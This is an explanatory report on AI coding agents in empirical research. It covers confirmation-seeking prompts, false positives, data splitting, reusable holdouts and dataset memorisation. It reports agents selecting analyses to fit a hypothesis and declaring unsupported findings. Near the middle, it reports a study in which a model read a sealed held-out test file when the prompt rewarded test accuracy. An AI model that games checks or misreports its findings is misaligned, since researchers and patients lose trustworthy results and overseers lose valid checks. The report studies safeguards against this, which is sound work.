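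The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed between those two extremes by 34 percentage points in the television study and 66 in the programming study. Telling the agent to look for confirmation caused the large shifts, while telling it only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

A second AI read the complete transcript of every run and rejected a third of them. It rejected 57% of the runs whose prompts pushed hardest for confirmation and 23% of those with neutral prompts. Among Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, the figures were 48% and 5%. An auditor who sees the whole search can therefore catch many flawed analyses, which the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study, who saw only a summary, could not do. But the type of analyst described in the prompt still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed.

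Miao and colleagues randomly shuffled one of their datasets to remove any link between immigration and support for the welfare state, then gave it to agents with opposite beliefs. The two groups' results still differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data. About two-fifths of the disagreement therefore remained with no effect in the data. The team did not shuffle the NHANES data on coffee, so nobody can say which of the agents that analyzed it were wrong.

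In these studies the agents chose among estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that the conclusion can change even when the estimates do not. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) 20 times each on the immigration question, first with a neutral prompt, then again with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

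Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs under the neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 under the new one. Its regressions hardly changed, though, with the average share of regression models in a run that showed a significant negative effect going from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in 3 runs under the neutral prompt and 5 under the new one. Of 72 human teams that had analyzed the same data, 8 found support.

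Claude Code mostly reached false findings by not setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. In the neutral condition, 11 of its 20 plans included such a rule, for instance that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. With the confirmatory prompt, only 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis. Only three runs openly loosened a criterion. Checking every coefficient in the paper would not catch this kind of false finding, because the coefficients are correct and only the abstract is wrong.

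Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a milder prompt, which told the agent that it believed immigration reduces support for welfare. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The average estimates did not change.

### Vitamin D and depression

Fa and Culjak told one agent to find an association between vitamin D and depression in NHANES and another to find none. The same gap between numbers and conclusions explains why the agents disagreed.

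Both agents reported how symptom scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 points, changed with the level of vitamin D in the blood. The first agent gave the change for every 10 nmol/L, and the second gave it for every 1 nmol/L. Multiplying the second agent's figures by ten puts them on the same scale.

| Agent's instruction | Change in score per 10 nmol/L | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
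|---|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | Fewer symptoms with more vitamin D |
| Find no association | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | No association |

The second agent's interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the two analyses are compatible. The second interval is more than twice as wide. The second agent chose an analysis too imprecise to detect an association of the size the first agent reported, then reported that there was no association. Even the association the first agent found is tiny. A difference of 50 nmol/L, roughly the gap between a deficient and an ample level, would correspond to a difference of about 0.2 points out of 27.

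The two intervals together suggest that any association is small and that these two analyses of the dataset do not settle whether it exists. A reader who saw only the verdicts would think the data could prove anything. Fa and Culjak published one run from each agent, so we can't tell from their demonstration how often agents reach conflicting verdicts, and nobody knows which of these two is false.

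### Agents that hold firm, and findings that date

There is fairly good evidence that some agents avoid leading with their strongest estimate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided it in the minimum-wage study, and when Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model about 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants, it did not lead with its strongest estimate in 97% of the reruns. GPT-6-Luna avoided it in 3 of 3,000 reruns, and GPT-6.1-Sol never did. Sonnet kept to the same analysis in about 90% of the reruns, whether or not that analysis looked significant in the subset. Luna's choice of analysis varied with the results. It returned to its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis looked favourable and in 7.2% of the others.

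Sonnet named the original authors in 19% of its sessions, so recognising a famous study might have explained its behaviour. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore disguised the data and reran the experiment. Sonnet still declined 98% of the time, and its choice of analysis still did not depend on the result.

Yet the same model led with a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials. Differences between the two tasks may explain this. The minimum-wage study comes with one question and a fairly standard analysis, which guide the agent's choices. The simulated trial has nine outcomes with no reason to prefer any of them, and the prompt asked for a finding without mentioning statistics. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has varied these features one at a time. But it would be unwise to infer from a model's refusal on one task that it is safe on another.

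Another objection is that results about particular models do not last. Gunsilius and colleagues cite Queen and Zou (2026), who found that most findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication. Miao and colleagues published their result in July 2026. That November, Gunsilius and colleagues could still reproduce it with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With that model, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs found a significant effect in the direction of their belief, as did 9 of 19 with the opposite view. No agent did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

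The objection makes most of the studies above weaker evidence about current models. Allen and Peterson tested models from 2025, as did Bertran and colleagues. Allen and Peterson suggested that pressure sways stronger models more easily, but later results do not clearly support this. In the simulated trials of November 2026, the stronger model from each company had the lower false-positive rate, though those trials applied a different kind of pressure.

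The objection is weaker against the simulated trials, which used recent models. GPT-6-Luna, which ignored the beliefs it had been given about immigration, still reported a false positive in 98% of them. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false positive whichever model does it, so a newer model can improve only by running fewer tests, by choosing which analysis to report on grounds other than its result, or by saying clearly what it did. Users would have to test each updated version to see whether it does any of these.

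### What nobody has measured on patient records

None of these experiments gave agents hospital records or a disease registry in which the right answer was known to be "no effect". The wellness trial came closest, but it used employee surveys. The coffee and vitamin D studies used real clinical measurements, but neither had a known answer. Bertran and colleagues used three datasets from sport, programming and politics. Figures such as 54% or 98% should therefore not be quoted as the false-positive rate of AI in clinical research.

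False positives are likely to be more common in patient records than in the simulated trials, where chance was their only source because treatment was assigned at random. In the registry, a drug with no effect on the kidneys can still be associated with more kidney injuries because sicker people took it, and with 40,000 patients even a slight imbalance may be statistically significant. Bertran and colleagues point to earlier drug-safety research by human analysts in which estimates for the same drug and outcome changed direction or lost significance depending on the database and study design. An agent that tries several designs could choose among those results. The registry also has 1,000 pairs to test, compared with 18 outcome measurements in the trial.

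Other features of clinical work might lower the rate. A clinician often has one drug and one outcome in mind, so the model does not choose what to test, and that choice seems to have caused most of the false findings in the simulated trials. A model may also be more careful with claims about patients than with claims about an employment programme. Nobody has tested either possibility. Nobody has given human researchers the same open request on the same data either, so it is also unknown how much of the problem comes from the agents rather than the request.

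## Setting patients aside before the model sees the data

If an agent can run hundreds of analyses and nobody can count them reliably, one solution is to test its finding on patients it has never seen. The agent searches one group, the exploration set, without limit. A single test then runs on a second group, the confirmation set, whose outcomes were not used in the search. If the drug does nothing, that test gives a false positive 5% of the time, however many analyses the agent ran beforehand.

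If each of GPT-6-Luna's 98 false findings in the simulated trials had then been checked with one fixed test on new participants, about five would have passed.

### The procedure

For the registry of 40,000 patients, the steps would be:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a person assigns each patient at random to the exploration set or the confirmation set and records the random seed. All of a patient's admissions, notes and test results go to the same side.
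2. The same person moves the confirmation patients' outcomes somewhere the agent cannot reach. This has to cover everything recorded after follow-up starts, because a dialysis order reveals a kidney injury as surely as the diagnosis code does.
3. The agent searches the exploration set. It can plot anything, redefine outcomes, move cut-offs and divide patients into subgroups.
4. The team fixes one hypothesis, or a short list, along with the complete program that will test it.
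5. Someone other than the agent runs that program once on the sealed outcomes, and the team reports the result whatever it is.

The agent can safely see how many confirmation patients took each drug, since those counts contain no information about who was harmed. Rehearsing step 5 with made-up outcomes catches most crashes while the real outcomes are still sealed. Fixing a crash after the outcomes are open gives another chance to choose an analysis by its result.

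Researchers should also estimate the effect size from the confirmation set alone. Pooling the two sets to get a narrower confidence interval would bring back part of the exaggeration that searching causes.

### Which patients to hold back

A random split is the easiest to make but the weakest test. Both parts come from the same hospital, years and doctors and differ only by chance, so a finding that depends on anything they share will pass.

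*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. An earlier automated system had found in these speeches the hypothesis that speakers who say "I ask unanimous consent" tend to be Republicans. The phrase predicted party well (p < 0.001). But members of the majority party say it most, whichever party that is, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. A random half of the speeches would still have confirmed the hypothesis, because about 95% of them would also have come from Republican-majority sessions.

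Holding back the most recent years of data instead of a random half of patients can expose drift, meaning changes over time in how a hospital treats patients, orders tests or keeps records. For example, US hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a pattern produced by the old codes would probably not reappear in later patients.

Holding back all of one hospital's patients can expose findings that come from local habits elsewhere. Suppose one hospital checks kidney function every day in patients on a certain drug and only occasionally in everyone else. It will record more cases of mild kidney injury among those patients even if the drug is harmless. A hospital that tests all its patients equally often would not show the excess.

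An external cohort is a group of patients from a different hospital, country or period than the patients whose data suggested the hypothesis. The most demanding kind comes from a dataset that other people collected for their own purposes. For example, researchers in the breast cancer project checked AutoDiscovery's finding in a separate set of patients.

| Patients held back | Errors that a failed confirmation can expose | Errors that can still pass |
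|---|---|---|
| A random half of the registry | Chance | Drift, local coding habits, confounding |
| The latest years | Chance, drift | Habits that stayed the same, confounding that persisted |
| Another hospital in the same registry | Chance, local coding and testing habits | Changes that affected both hospitals, confounding common to both |
| A cohort collected separately, for example in another country | Chance, and any of the others if the cohort differs in that respect | Confounding, wherever doctors choose patients for the drug in the same way |

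Confounding, in which the drug and the outcome share a cause such as severe illness, is the hardest of these errors to remove. Suppose the registry's blood-pressure drug does nothing to the kidneys, but doctors everywhere give it to sicker people, so 7.2% of those who take it have a kidney injury, compared with 5.0% of the others. A confirmation set with 5,000 patients in each group would show about the same gap, with a p-value of roughly 4 in a million. The team would be wrong to attribute this real difference to the drug, and holding back more patients would only make the p-value smaller. Only a cohort in which doctors prescribe by a different rule, or a trial that assigns the drug at random, could reveal the mistake.

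A failure to replicate is harder to interpret in an external cohort than in a random half of the original data. If a finding fails in a random half, either it was due to chance or the half was too small to detect it. In another country, the drug may also work differently, for example because patients are younger or take a lower dose. A team with enough patients can use a random half of its own data to check whether a finding was due to chance, and an external cohort to find out whether it holds elsewhere.

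### How a split fails

Most failures happen because information passes unintentionally between the patients set aside and the data the model sees. A 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, classifies the ways this leakage can happen during data collection, preparation, modelling and evaluation. It found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields. The best measurements of the effects of leakage come from studies that predict a diagnosis or a trait, where it produces accuracy that disappears in new people.

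The most common mistake is preparing the data on all the rows before splitting them, as the agent in the registry did when it tried out cut-offs for kidney injury on all 40,000 patients. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can inflate results, using brain scans from several hundred young people to predict attention problems. When they chose the most informative 5% of brain connections without the people reserved for testing, the predictions were useless, with a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and actual scores. The correlation rose to 0.48 when they included those people in the selection.

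The same mistake added only 0.03 when they predicted age, which scans predict very well anyway. So leakage does the most harm where the real effect is weakest, as it is for most of the registry's 1,000 pairs. The harm also depends on which preparation step uses all the rows. Correcting for differences between scanning sites that way made almost no difference, and adjusting for background variables slightly lowered the correlations. The dangerous step is choosing variables or definitions by how well they separate patients by outcome. Leakage would probably inflate a test of one drug on one outcome less than it inflated these results, because thousands of brain connections give noise more chances to look like a real effect.

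Information can also leak between the two sides of a split when patients appear more than once. Hospital data usually have one row per admission, and a program that splits rows at random will put some of a patient's admissions on each side. If one frail patient on the drug has four kidney injuries, two may help to suggest the hypothesis and the other two may help to confirm it. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found this problem in studies that try to detect schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. Researchers cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and often split the data by segment instead of by person, so a model could learn to recognise individuals. Of 95 papers, 61 made this error, selected variables using all the data, or did both. In one dataset of 28 people, a standard method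 scored 97% when Racz and Csukly split by segment and 65% when they split by person.

The agent may also open the file of held-back data. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where that file was and asked it to write an analysis program, 50 times under each of several conditions. With ordinary instructions, none of the programs read the file. When the prompt rewarded only accuracy on the held-back data and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read it. None of the same programs could read the file when Sargsyan ran them in an environment where the operating system had removed it.

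The second prompt all but told the model to cheat, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would try to cheat in normal use. It does show that an instruction is a weak safeguard when someone else can add another instruction. Keeping the held-out file out of the agent's environment is a much stronger safeguard and takes little effort.

Removing the held-out file protects only private data. Anyone can download NHANES, so an agent with internet access could fetch the held-out participants again, and the model may have been trained on published results from the same cohort. For public datasets, the confirmation set has to come from a different source or from a survey cycle released after the model was trained.

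People can also invalidate a split by redrawing it after they see a result. If the random half gives a p-value of 0.09, someone can draw another half with a new seed in a few seconds. Step 1 therefore includes recording the seed before anyone has seen a result.

### A second look after a failed test

Suppose the kidney hypothesis fails in the confirmation set, and the agent suggests testing it again, this time only in men over 70. Whether the second test is valid depends on what the agent learned from the first.

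If the agent saw a table of confirmation outcomes by age and sex, those outcomes influenced its choice of the new hypothesis, so the team can no longer use the sealed patients to test it. Those patients now count as exploration patients, and the team needs new patients for confirmation.

If the agent learned only that the test failed, the damage is limited. Everything else it knows comes from the exploration set, so its next hypothesis doesn't depend on any other detail of the sealed outcomes. The team can run both tests at a threshold of 0.025, provided it set that threshold before the first. Running both at 0.05, on the grounds that the failed test doesn't count, would raise the chance of a false positive towards 10%.

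Longer exchanges need larger corrections. If the agent continues after both "yes" and "no", it could propose either of two hypotheses after one answer, any of four after two, and any of 1,024 after ten. A valid correction has to cover all of them, including those on paths the exchange never took. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this counting in REUSE, a method for agents that repeatedly modify a system and check it against the same test set. REUSE returns only its decision and divides a total error budget, for example 0.05, among all possible sequences of decisions. When the agent submits one candidate at a time, the first comparison gets 0.0125 of that 0.05, and the tenth, after nine rejections, gets about 0.0002.

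One experiment tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest, with 30 runs of 200 rounds each and a test set of 2,000 records. Accepting whichever candidate scored best produced about 390 improvements, 75 of them false. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, none of them false, and the final programs were equally accurate. This is encouraging, but the task allowed large improvements (about 7 percentage points of accuracy), which could be found even with strict thresholds. In a registry where most hypotheses are false and the real effects are small, REUSE would miss more of the real effects.

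Companies face a similar problem when they update a diagnostic algorithm and want to show each time that the new version is better. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, addresses this kind of repeated testing and includes an example on episodes of acutely low blood pressure.

### The reusable holdout

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known method for testing many hypotheses on the same held-out data. It first shows how an apparently careful analyst can go wrong. The researchers generated 20,000 records with 10,000 variables each, labelled them at random so that no variable could predict the label, and held out half of them. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the first half, kept only those that also correlated in the held-out half, and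 combined the best 500 into a prediction rule. The rule appeared to be right 63% of the time in both halves, but on new records it was right 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The held-out result was misleading because the analyst's checks on that half had decided which variables went into the rule.

One remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the sealed patients' data. The analyst calculates a figure on the exploration set, such as the share of patients on a drug who had a kidney injury, and submits it. The program calculates the same figure on the sealed patients. If the two are close, it returns the exploration figure, so the analyst learns only that the figure held up. If they are far apart, it returns the sealed figure with some random noise added. The cut-off for "close" is also slightly random.

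The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any individual. It ensures that changing one person's record barely changes the chance of getting any particular answer. This also limits overfitting, because an analyst who sees only such answers cannot easily fit a hypothesis to the quirks of particular patients.

Adding noise considerably reduces the number of patients needed. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, a shorter overview by the same group, explains that using new patients for every question makes the required number grow in proportion to the number of questions, whereas with added noise it grows roughly with the square root. A hundred questions would therefore need something like 10 times as many patients as one question, instead of 100 times, although the constants in these formulas are large enough to matter in practice.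 Thresholdout needs fewer still, because confirming a figure reveals so little. It reaches its limit only when the number of failed checks is on the order of the square of the number of sealed patients, or when the total number of questions becomes astronomically large.

The first of three difficulties for a hospital registry is precision. Dwork and colleagues treated figures within 0.04 of each other as close in their demonstration. The registry's kidney finding is a gap of 2.2 percentage points, or 0.022. Even if the sealed patients showed no gap, a program with the 0.04 setting would usually return the exploration set's 2.2 points as confirmed. A narrower setting needs many more patients.

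Thresholdout also assumes that every record is an independent draw from one population, and its proof in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) depends on this. Patients from a later year or another hospital are not draws from the same population. If they formed the holdout set, many figures would differ from those in the training data for reasons other than overfitting, and each difference would use up part of the budget. The same paper offers a second method, based on giving very short answers, that can test more kinds of statement.

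Thresholdout answers questions about averages, but a clinical study usually needs an adjusted regression with a p-value. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method that accepts a much wider class of hypotheses and does not limit the number of bad ones in the way Thresholdout does. The method assumes that the analyst explores on one set and uses the protected set to confirm a hypothesis before publishing it. It suits an agent because most of the hypotheses an agent proposes will be wrong.

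A small team with one registry will rarely need any of this. It can limit itself to two or three looks at the set-aside patients, return only pass or fail each time, and divide the significance threshold among the looks in advance.

### What a split costs

Setting patients aside reduces statistical power by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose 1,000 registry patients qualify for a comparison, 500 on a drug and 500 not, and the drug changes a measurement such as blood pressure by 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between patients. If all 1,000 are tested, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063 standard deviations, so the true effect is 3.16 standard errors. At the 0.05 threshold, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which will happen about 89% of the time.

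Now suppose the agent tests 20 hypotheses, of which only this one is true, and logs every test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 20, giving 0.0025. The estimated effect must then be at least 3.02 standard errors from zero, and the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 56%.

With a half-and-half split, the agent tests the 20 hypotheses on 500 patients and retests the one with the smallest p-value on the other 500. Each half has 250 patients per group, so the true effect is only 2.24 standard errors. The smallest p-value among the 19 false hypotheses is usually quite low by chance, so the true hypothesis beats them all in the exploration set only about 54% of the time, if their results are independent. The test in the confirmation set then detects the effect about 61% of the time. The whole procedure therefore finds the true effect about 33% of the time.

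| Plan for 1,000 patients and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| One hypothesis fixed in advance, tested on everyone | 89% |
| 20 logged tests on everyone, with Bonferroni | 56% |
| Half-and-half split, best of 20 carried forward | 33% |
| Half-and-half split, best three of 20 carried forward, with Bonferroni for three | 33% |
| 1,000 logged tests on everyone, with Bonferroni | 19% |
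| Half-and-half split, best of 1,000 carried forward | 8% |

Carrying three hypotheses forward doesn't help here. The true hypothesis is selected in the exploration set 76% of the time instead of 54%, but the stricter threshold in the confirmation set cancels the gain. Correcting for multiple tests still does better than splitting the data when there are 1,000 tests. When someone has written down every test in advance, it is better to test all the patients and apply the correction than to set some aside.

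The correction requires knowing how many tests were run, though, and with an agent there may be no reliable count. GPT-6.1-Sol's counts of its own specifications ranged from 12 to 1,252 on shuffled versions of one dataset. With the 1,000 patients here, correcting for 12 tests would leave 62% power and correcting for 1,252 would leave 17%, and neither correction would make the p-value valid. Splitting the data keeps the false-positive rate at 5% without any count, so it is worthwhile when the search cannot be counted, as is usual when an agent has explored freely.

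More patients make the choice easier. With 4,000 qualifying patients instead of 1,000, the split would detect the same effect more than 95% of the time. In a registry, the relevant number is how many people took the drug. If only 500 of 40,000 did, the other 39,500 records add little.

### Lock Before Reveal

Splitting the data means using some patients only to search for hypotheses and others only to test them. A method from He and colleagues lets every patient in a randomised trial be used for both. Under their rule, Lock Before Reveal, an analysis must be fixed before the agent sees the outcomes that analysis will use.

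The method divides the participants into batches, ten in their experiments, with up to 300 people or other units in each. Every batch goes through the same steps:

1. The agent proposes programs that calculate background variables from each participant's history before the trial, such as the number of earlier hospital visits. Variables that predict the outcome make the estimate of the treatment effect more precise.
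2. The system fits its prediction models on the outcomes already released and locks the complete analysis.
3. It reveals the new batch's outcomes, applies the locked analysis to them and records the result permanently.
4. It uses the same outcomes to score the agent's new proposals. Those that improve the predictions join the analysis for the next batch.

The final estimate is the average over all participants. The system can use outcomes from batch 4 to improve its analysis of batch 5, but not to change its analysis of batch 4.

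He and colleagues tested the rule in their zero-effect experiments. Eleven models reported an effect 11.1% of the time when they searched the full data, compared with 7.5% in their first analyses. Under Lock Before Reveal, the same models reported an effect 6.8% of the time. The difference between 6.8% and 7.5% is small enough to be noise, so the rule removed the inflation caused by searching.

Both figures are somewhat above 5%. A larger check with 2,000 new random assignments suggests that the method isn't the cause, since its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.9% to 95.0% of the time. Another check suggests that timing matters. When He and colleagues ran the programs written under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate rose again to 8.8% to 12.1%, depending on the model.

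The rule also used the data more efficiently. Compared with using no background variables, an ordinary split that used three batches to search and seven to estimate gave confidence intervals 2% to 7% wider, while Lock Before Reveal gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower.

The estimate needs random assignment because of how it corrects prediction errors. The system predicts each participant's outcome with and without treatment, then adds a correction based on the error in the prediction for the condition the person was actually in. Suppose the model predicts blood pressures that are 4 points too low for everyone. If half the participants get the treatment, the formula doubles each error, adding 8 points for a treated person and subtracting 8 for an untreated one. With equal numbers in the two groups, these corrections cancel, however bad the model is.

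In a registry, doctors decide who gets the drug. If 70% of these patients took it and the formula still assumes 50%, the corrections average 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8, and a drug that does nothing appears to raise blood pressure by 3.2 points. A researcher can estimate each patient's chance of getting the drug from the records, but the estimate will be wrong if the records leave out information the doctor used to decide. Locking the analysis before each batch would still stop the agent from choosing it by its result, but would not remove this bias.

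The four databases in the zero-effect test covered motor racing, classified advertisements, online product reviews and beer ratings, not medicine. The broader tests of precision included two tasks built from a register of clinical trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the interval was 12% narrower on one and about 1% wider on the other, so the benefit depends on how well past records predict the outcome.

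The agent in these experiments also studied the effect of one treatment on one outcome throughout, and searched only for better adjustments. If it had switched the outcome from kidney injuries to strokes after the fourth batch, the final average would have mixed two different effects. An agent that is still looking for a hypothesis needs an exploration set first.

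## Deciding what the model may know when it proposes hypotheses

A sealed confirmation set protects a test only if the model proposed the hypothesis without information about the sealed patients. That information can still reach the model through a summary table or a published paper, and language models are trained on many papers. Whoever splits the registry therefore also has to decide what the model may see before it proposes hypotheses.

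### What the model gains from each kind of information

| What the model receives | What it gains | How the hypothesis can become tied to the test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Variable names and descriptions | A way to apply its general medical knowledge | The model recalls published results from the same patients |
| The literature | Recent findings, mechanisms, known gaps | Some of the papers used the same patients |
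| Summary statistics | Knowledge of which hypotheses the data can test | The tables include outcomes of the confirmation patients |
| Rows from the exploration set | Patterns that nobody has published | Someone prepared the data before splitting it |
| Earlier test results | No repeats of failed ideas | The results reveal more than pass or fail on the confirmation set |

A language model can infer some effects from variable names alone or with short descriptions. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, gave language models the names and short descriptions of the variables in a dataset and asked how strongly each would affect the outcome. They used the guesses as the starting point for a regression on as few as 20 rows. Across 18 outside datasets, the guesses clearly improved predictions in six, made them more than 5% worse in four, and changed little in the rest. In three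 further problems, where the true effects followed from a formula left out of the prompt, the model got the direction of every real effect right but the sizes wrong. Most of these results come from one small Google model, so a stronger model may do better.

Even a rough sense of which drug effects are plausible helps in the registry. Suppose the model sees only the names of the 40 drugs and 25 outcomes, with no patient data, and picks 50 pairs, 10 of which are real. A random choice of 50 would include two or three real ones. The model's selection raises the starting odds that a pair is real from 1:19 to 1:4. A significant result from a planned test then raises them to 4:1, an 80% chance that the effect is real, compared with 46% for a pair drawn from the whole pool.

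*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) reports a similar gain in an analysis of side effects in clinical trials. The method that started from a model's general medical knowledge used 80% of the data and did as well as a conventional method that used all of it.

Models generate better hypotheses from literature and data together than from either alone. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating hypotheses on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and signs of stress in online posts, and the best method combined literature and data. On its artificial datasets, where the true hypotheses were known, the best systems recovered 93.8% of them in the easy versions and 38.8% in the hardest.

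### When the model has already read the result

Suppose that in 2021 a team used the registry to compare 1,000 patients on the blood-pressure drug with 1,000 similar patients. The team found 72 kidney injuries against 50 (p = 0.04) and published a paper. The drug in fact does nothing to the kidneys. A language model later trains on that paper.

A second team splits the registry at random, seals one half and asks the model for hypotheses. The model proposes that the drug harms the kidneys and offers a sensible mechanism. The team writes down the analysis, then runs it once on the sealed half, which contains about 500 of the original patients from each group.

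The sealed half will show about 36 injuries against 25, because a random half of the patients contains, on average, half of the original excess. With groups of this size, an excess of about 15 is significant, and the random split will produce one that large about 24% of the time. In new patients, a harmless drug would show a significant excess only 2.5% of the time. If the original p-value had been 0.001, the sealed half would confirm the false finding about 70% of the time.

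The second team handled the file properly, but the first team had already searched the same patients, and the result of that search reached the second study through the model. This is leakage, which correcting for multiple tests won't fix. Even if the effect were real, the second team's test would have added little evidence to the first team's paper, because both results came from the same patients.

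The risk that a model has already learned results from a dataset is greatest for the datasets researchers use most. NHANES, MIMIC and UK Biobank have each supplied the data for many papers. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) uses a model's assessments of which variables matter and treats them as "a genuine a priori distribution" because they rest on descriptions and general knowledge. That holds only if the general knowledge does not include results from the dataset being tested.

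### Predicting NHANES associations

In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues measured how well a model can predict the associations in one of these cohorts. They calculated 115,056 correlations between 560 exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and 268 traits in 80,000 American adults who took part in NHANES between 1999 and 2018. They then sampled 1,500 exposure-trait pairs, a third of which were significant after the Bonferroni correction. Another third passed only the looser false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The rest were not significant.

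An OpenAI o1 model from August 2024, prompted to act as an epidemiologist, predicted the direction, size and p-value of each correlation and rated the strength of the evidence. The table shows how well its predicted directions agreed with NHANES. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The groups overlap because two are based on the sampling and two on the model's ratings.

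| Pairs | Same direction as NHANES | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 23 that the model rated as high evidence | 73% | 0.49 |
| 500 significant after Bonferroni | 65% | 0.25 |
| 500 significant only after the looser correction | 43% | 0.09 |
| 1,233 that the model rated as borderline | 12% | about 0 |

The model did fairly well on strong associations and no better than chance on weak ones. Random guessing between two directions would score higher than 12%, so the model presumably often predicted no direction at all. The 73% comes from only 23 pairs, and the true figure could be anywhere from about a half to nearly nine-tenths. Predicted and actual sizes correlated at only 0.21, and 41% of the references the model cited were unverifiable.

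The design can't distinguish between two explanations for the successes. The model may have inferred from general biological knowledge that an exposure raises a trait, or its training data may have included papers that report the association in NHANES. Either would make it best at strong, well-known associations. A researcher who treats the 65% as independent support for the NHANES results might therefore be counting some of the same participants twice.

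### Evidence that models memorize datasets

Most of the direct evidence concerns memorized rows of data. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that language models had memorized many popular public tables word for word and made better predictions on tables from their training data than on newer ones. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) criticizes five papers for testing models on public tables, including a well-known one on diabetes in Pima women, without checking whether the tables were in the models' training data.

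Prior exposure to a table can matter even when a model cannot recite it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid some values in a row and asked models to pick the right ones from five options. They found signs of prior exposure for four of eight public tables, and these signs were generally stronger in larger models. They found none for the Pima diabetes table or a table on blood donors, though they stress that their test can reveal exposure but not rule it out.

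Evidence on hospital records is more reassuring. *Osler* (2026) describes two medical models that drew about a third of their training data from MIMIC-IV. When prompted with the openings of 300 discharge notes from that database, one of the models never reproduced more than one word fragment in a row. Both models were small, and the test covered only verbatim text.

Models that predict diagnoses retain traces of individual patients. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in each of four clinical datasets, then compared predictions for the same person from models that had and had not seen that person's history. In emergency department records, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later visits, compared with 0.04% for logistic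 regression. In a heart-tracing dataset, some effects persisted for more than 25 years. None of these were language models, but an agent may well adjust for an existing risk score. If the model behind that score was trained on the confirmation patients, the score can carry their outcomes into the test.

None of this work measures the route in the kidney example, where a model needs to remember only one sentence from an abstract and no rows of data. Models recall published findings easily, which is much of why people consult them. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring this route. Its agents reproduced social-science papers about equally well whether the papers appeared before or after the models' training data ended. But the sample was small, and a model has little need to rely on memory when it reproduces a paper from its stated methods.

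### Renamed variables, new patients and unpublished cohorts

One remedy is to hide the variable names. When Zou and Liu replaced every name with a label such as "feature_1" and removed the description of the dataset, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed zero effect for every variable on every attempt. Renaming therefore blocks recall, but it also blocks medical reasoning, because a model that sees only feature_7 and feature_12 cannot tell whether either one relates to the kidneys. Similarly, *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that, outside medicine, a model had more difficulty recovering known equations from data when the variables had neutral labels.

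Partial renaming does little to hide what the variables are. Zou and Liu found that the model followed the descriptions when column names were neutral, and often ignored shuffled descriptions when the real names were in place. The values can also reveal a variable. For example, a score that runs from 0 to 27 in a psychiatric registry is probably the PHQ-9. Renaming suits a search for patterns in the exploration set, where the team can fix the hypothesis before restoring the names and asking what the pattern might mean.

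Testing on patients treated after the model's training data end is a stronger remedy. Zou and Liu used New York home sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen, and the model's guesses still cut prediction error by 5.8% with 20 rows. They point out that the model could not have memorized these rows but could still remember long-standing relationships. This is acceptable for a clinical test, because a true relationship should also appear in new patients, while a fluke will appear only as often as chance allows. An association caused by confounding that persists over time will still pass the test.

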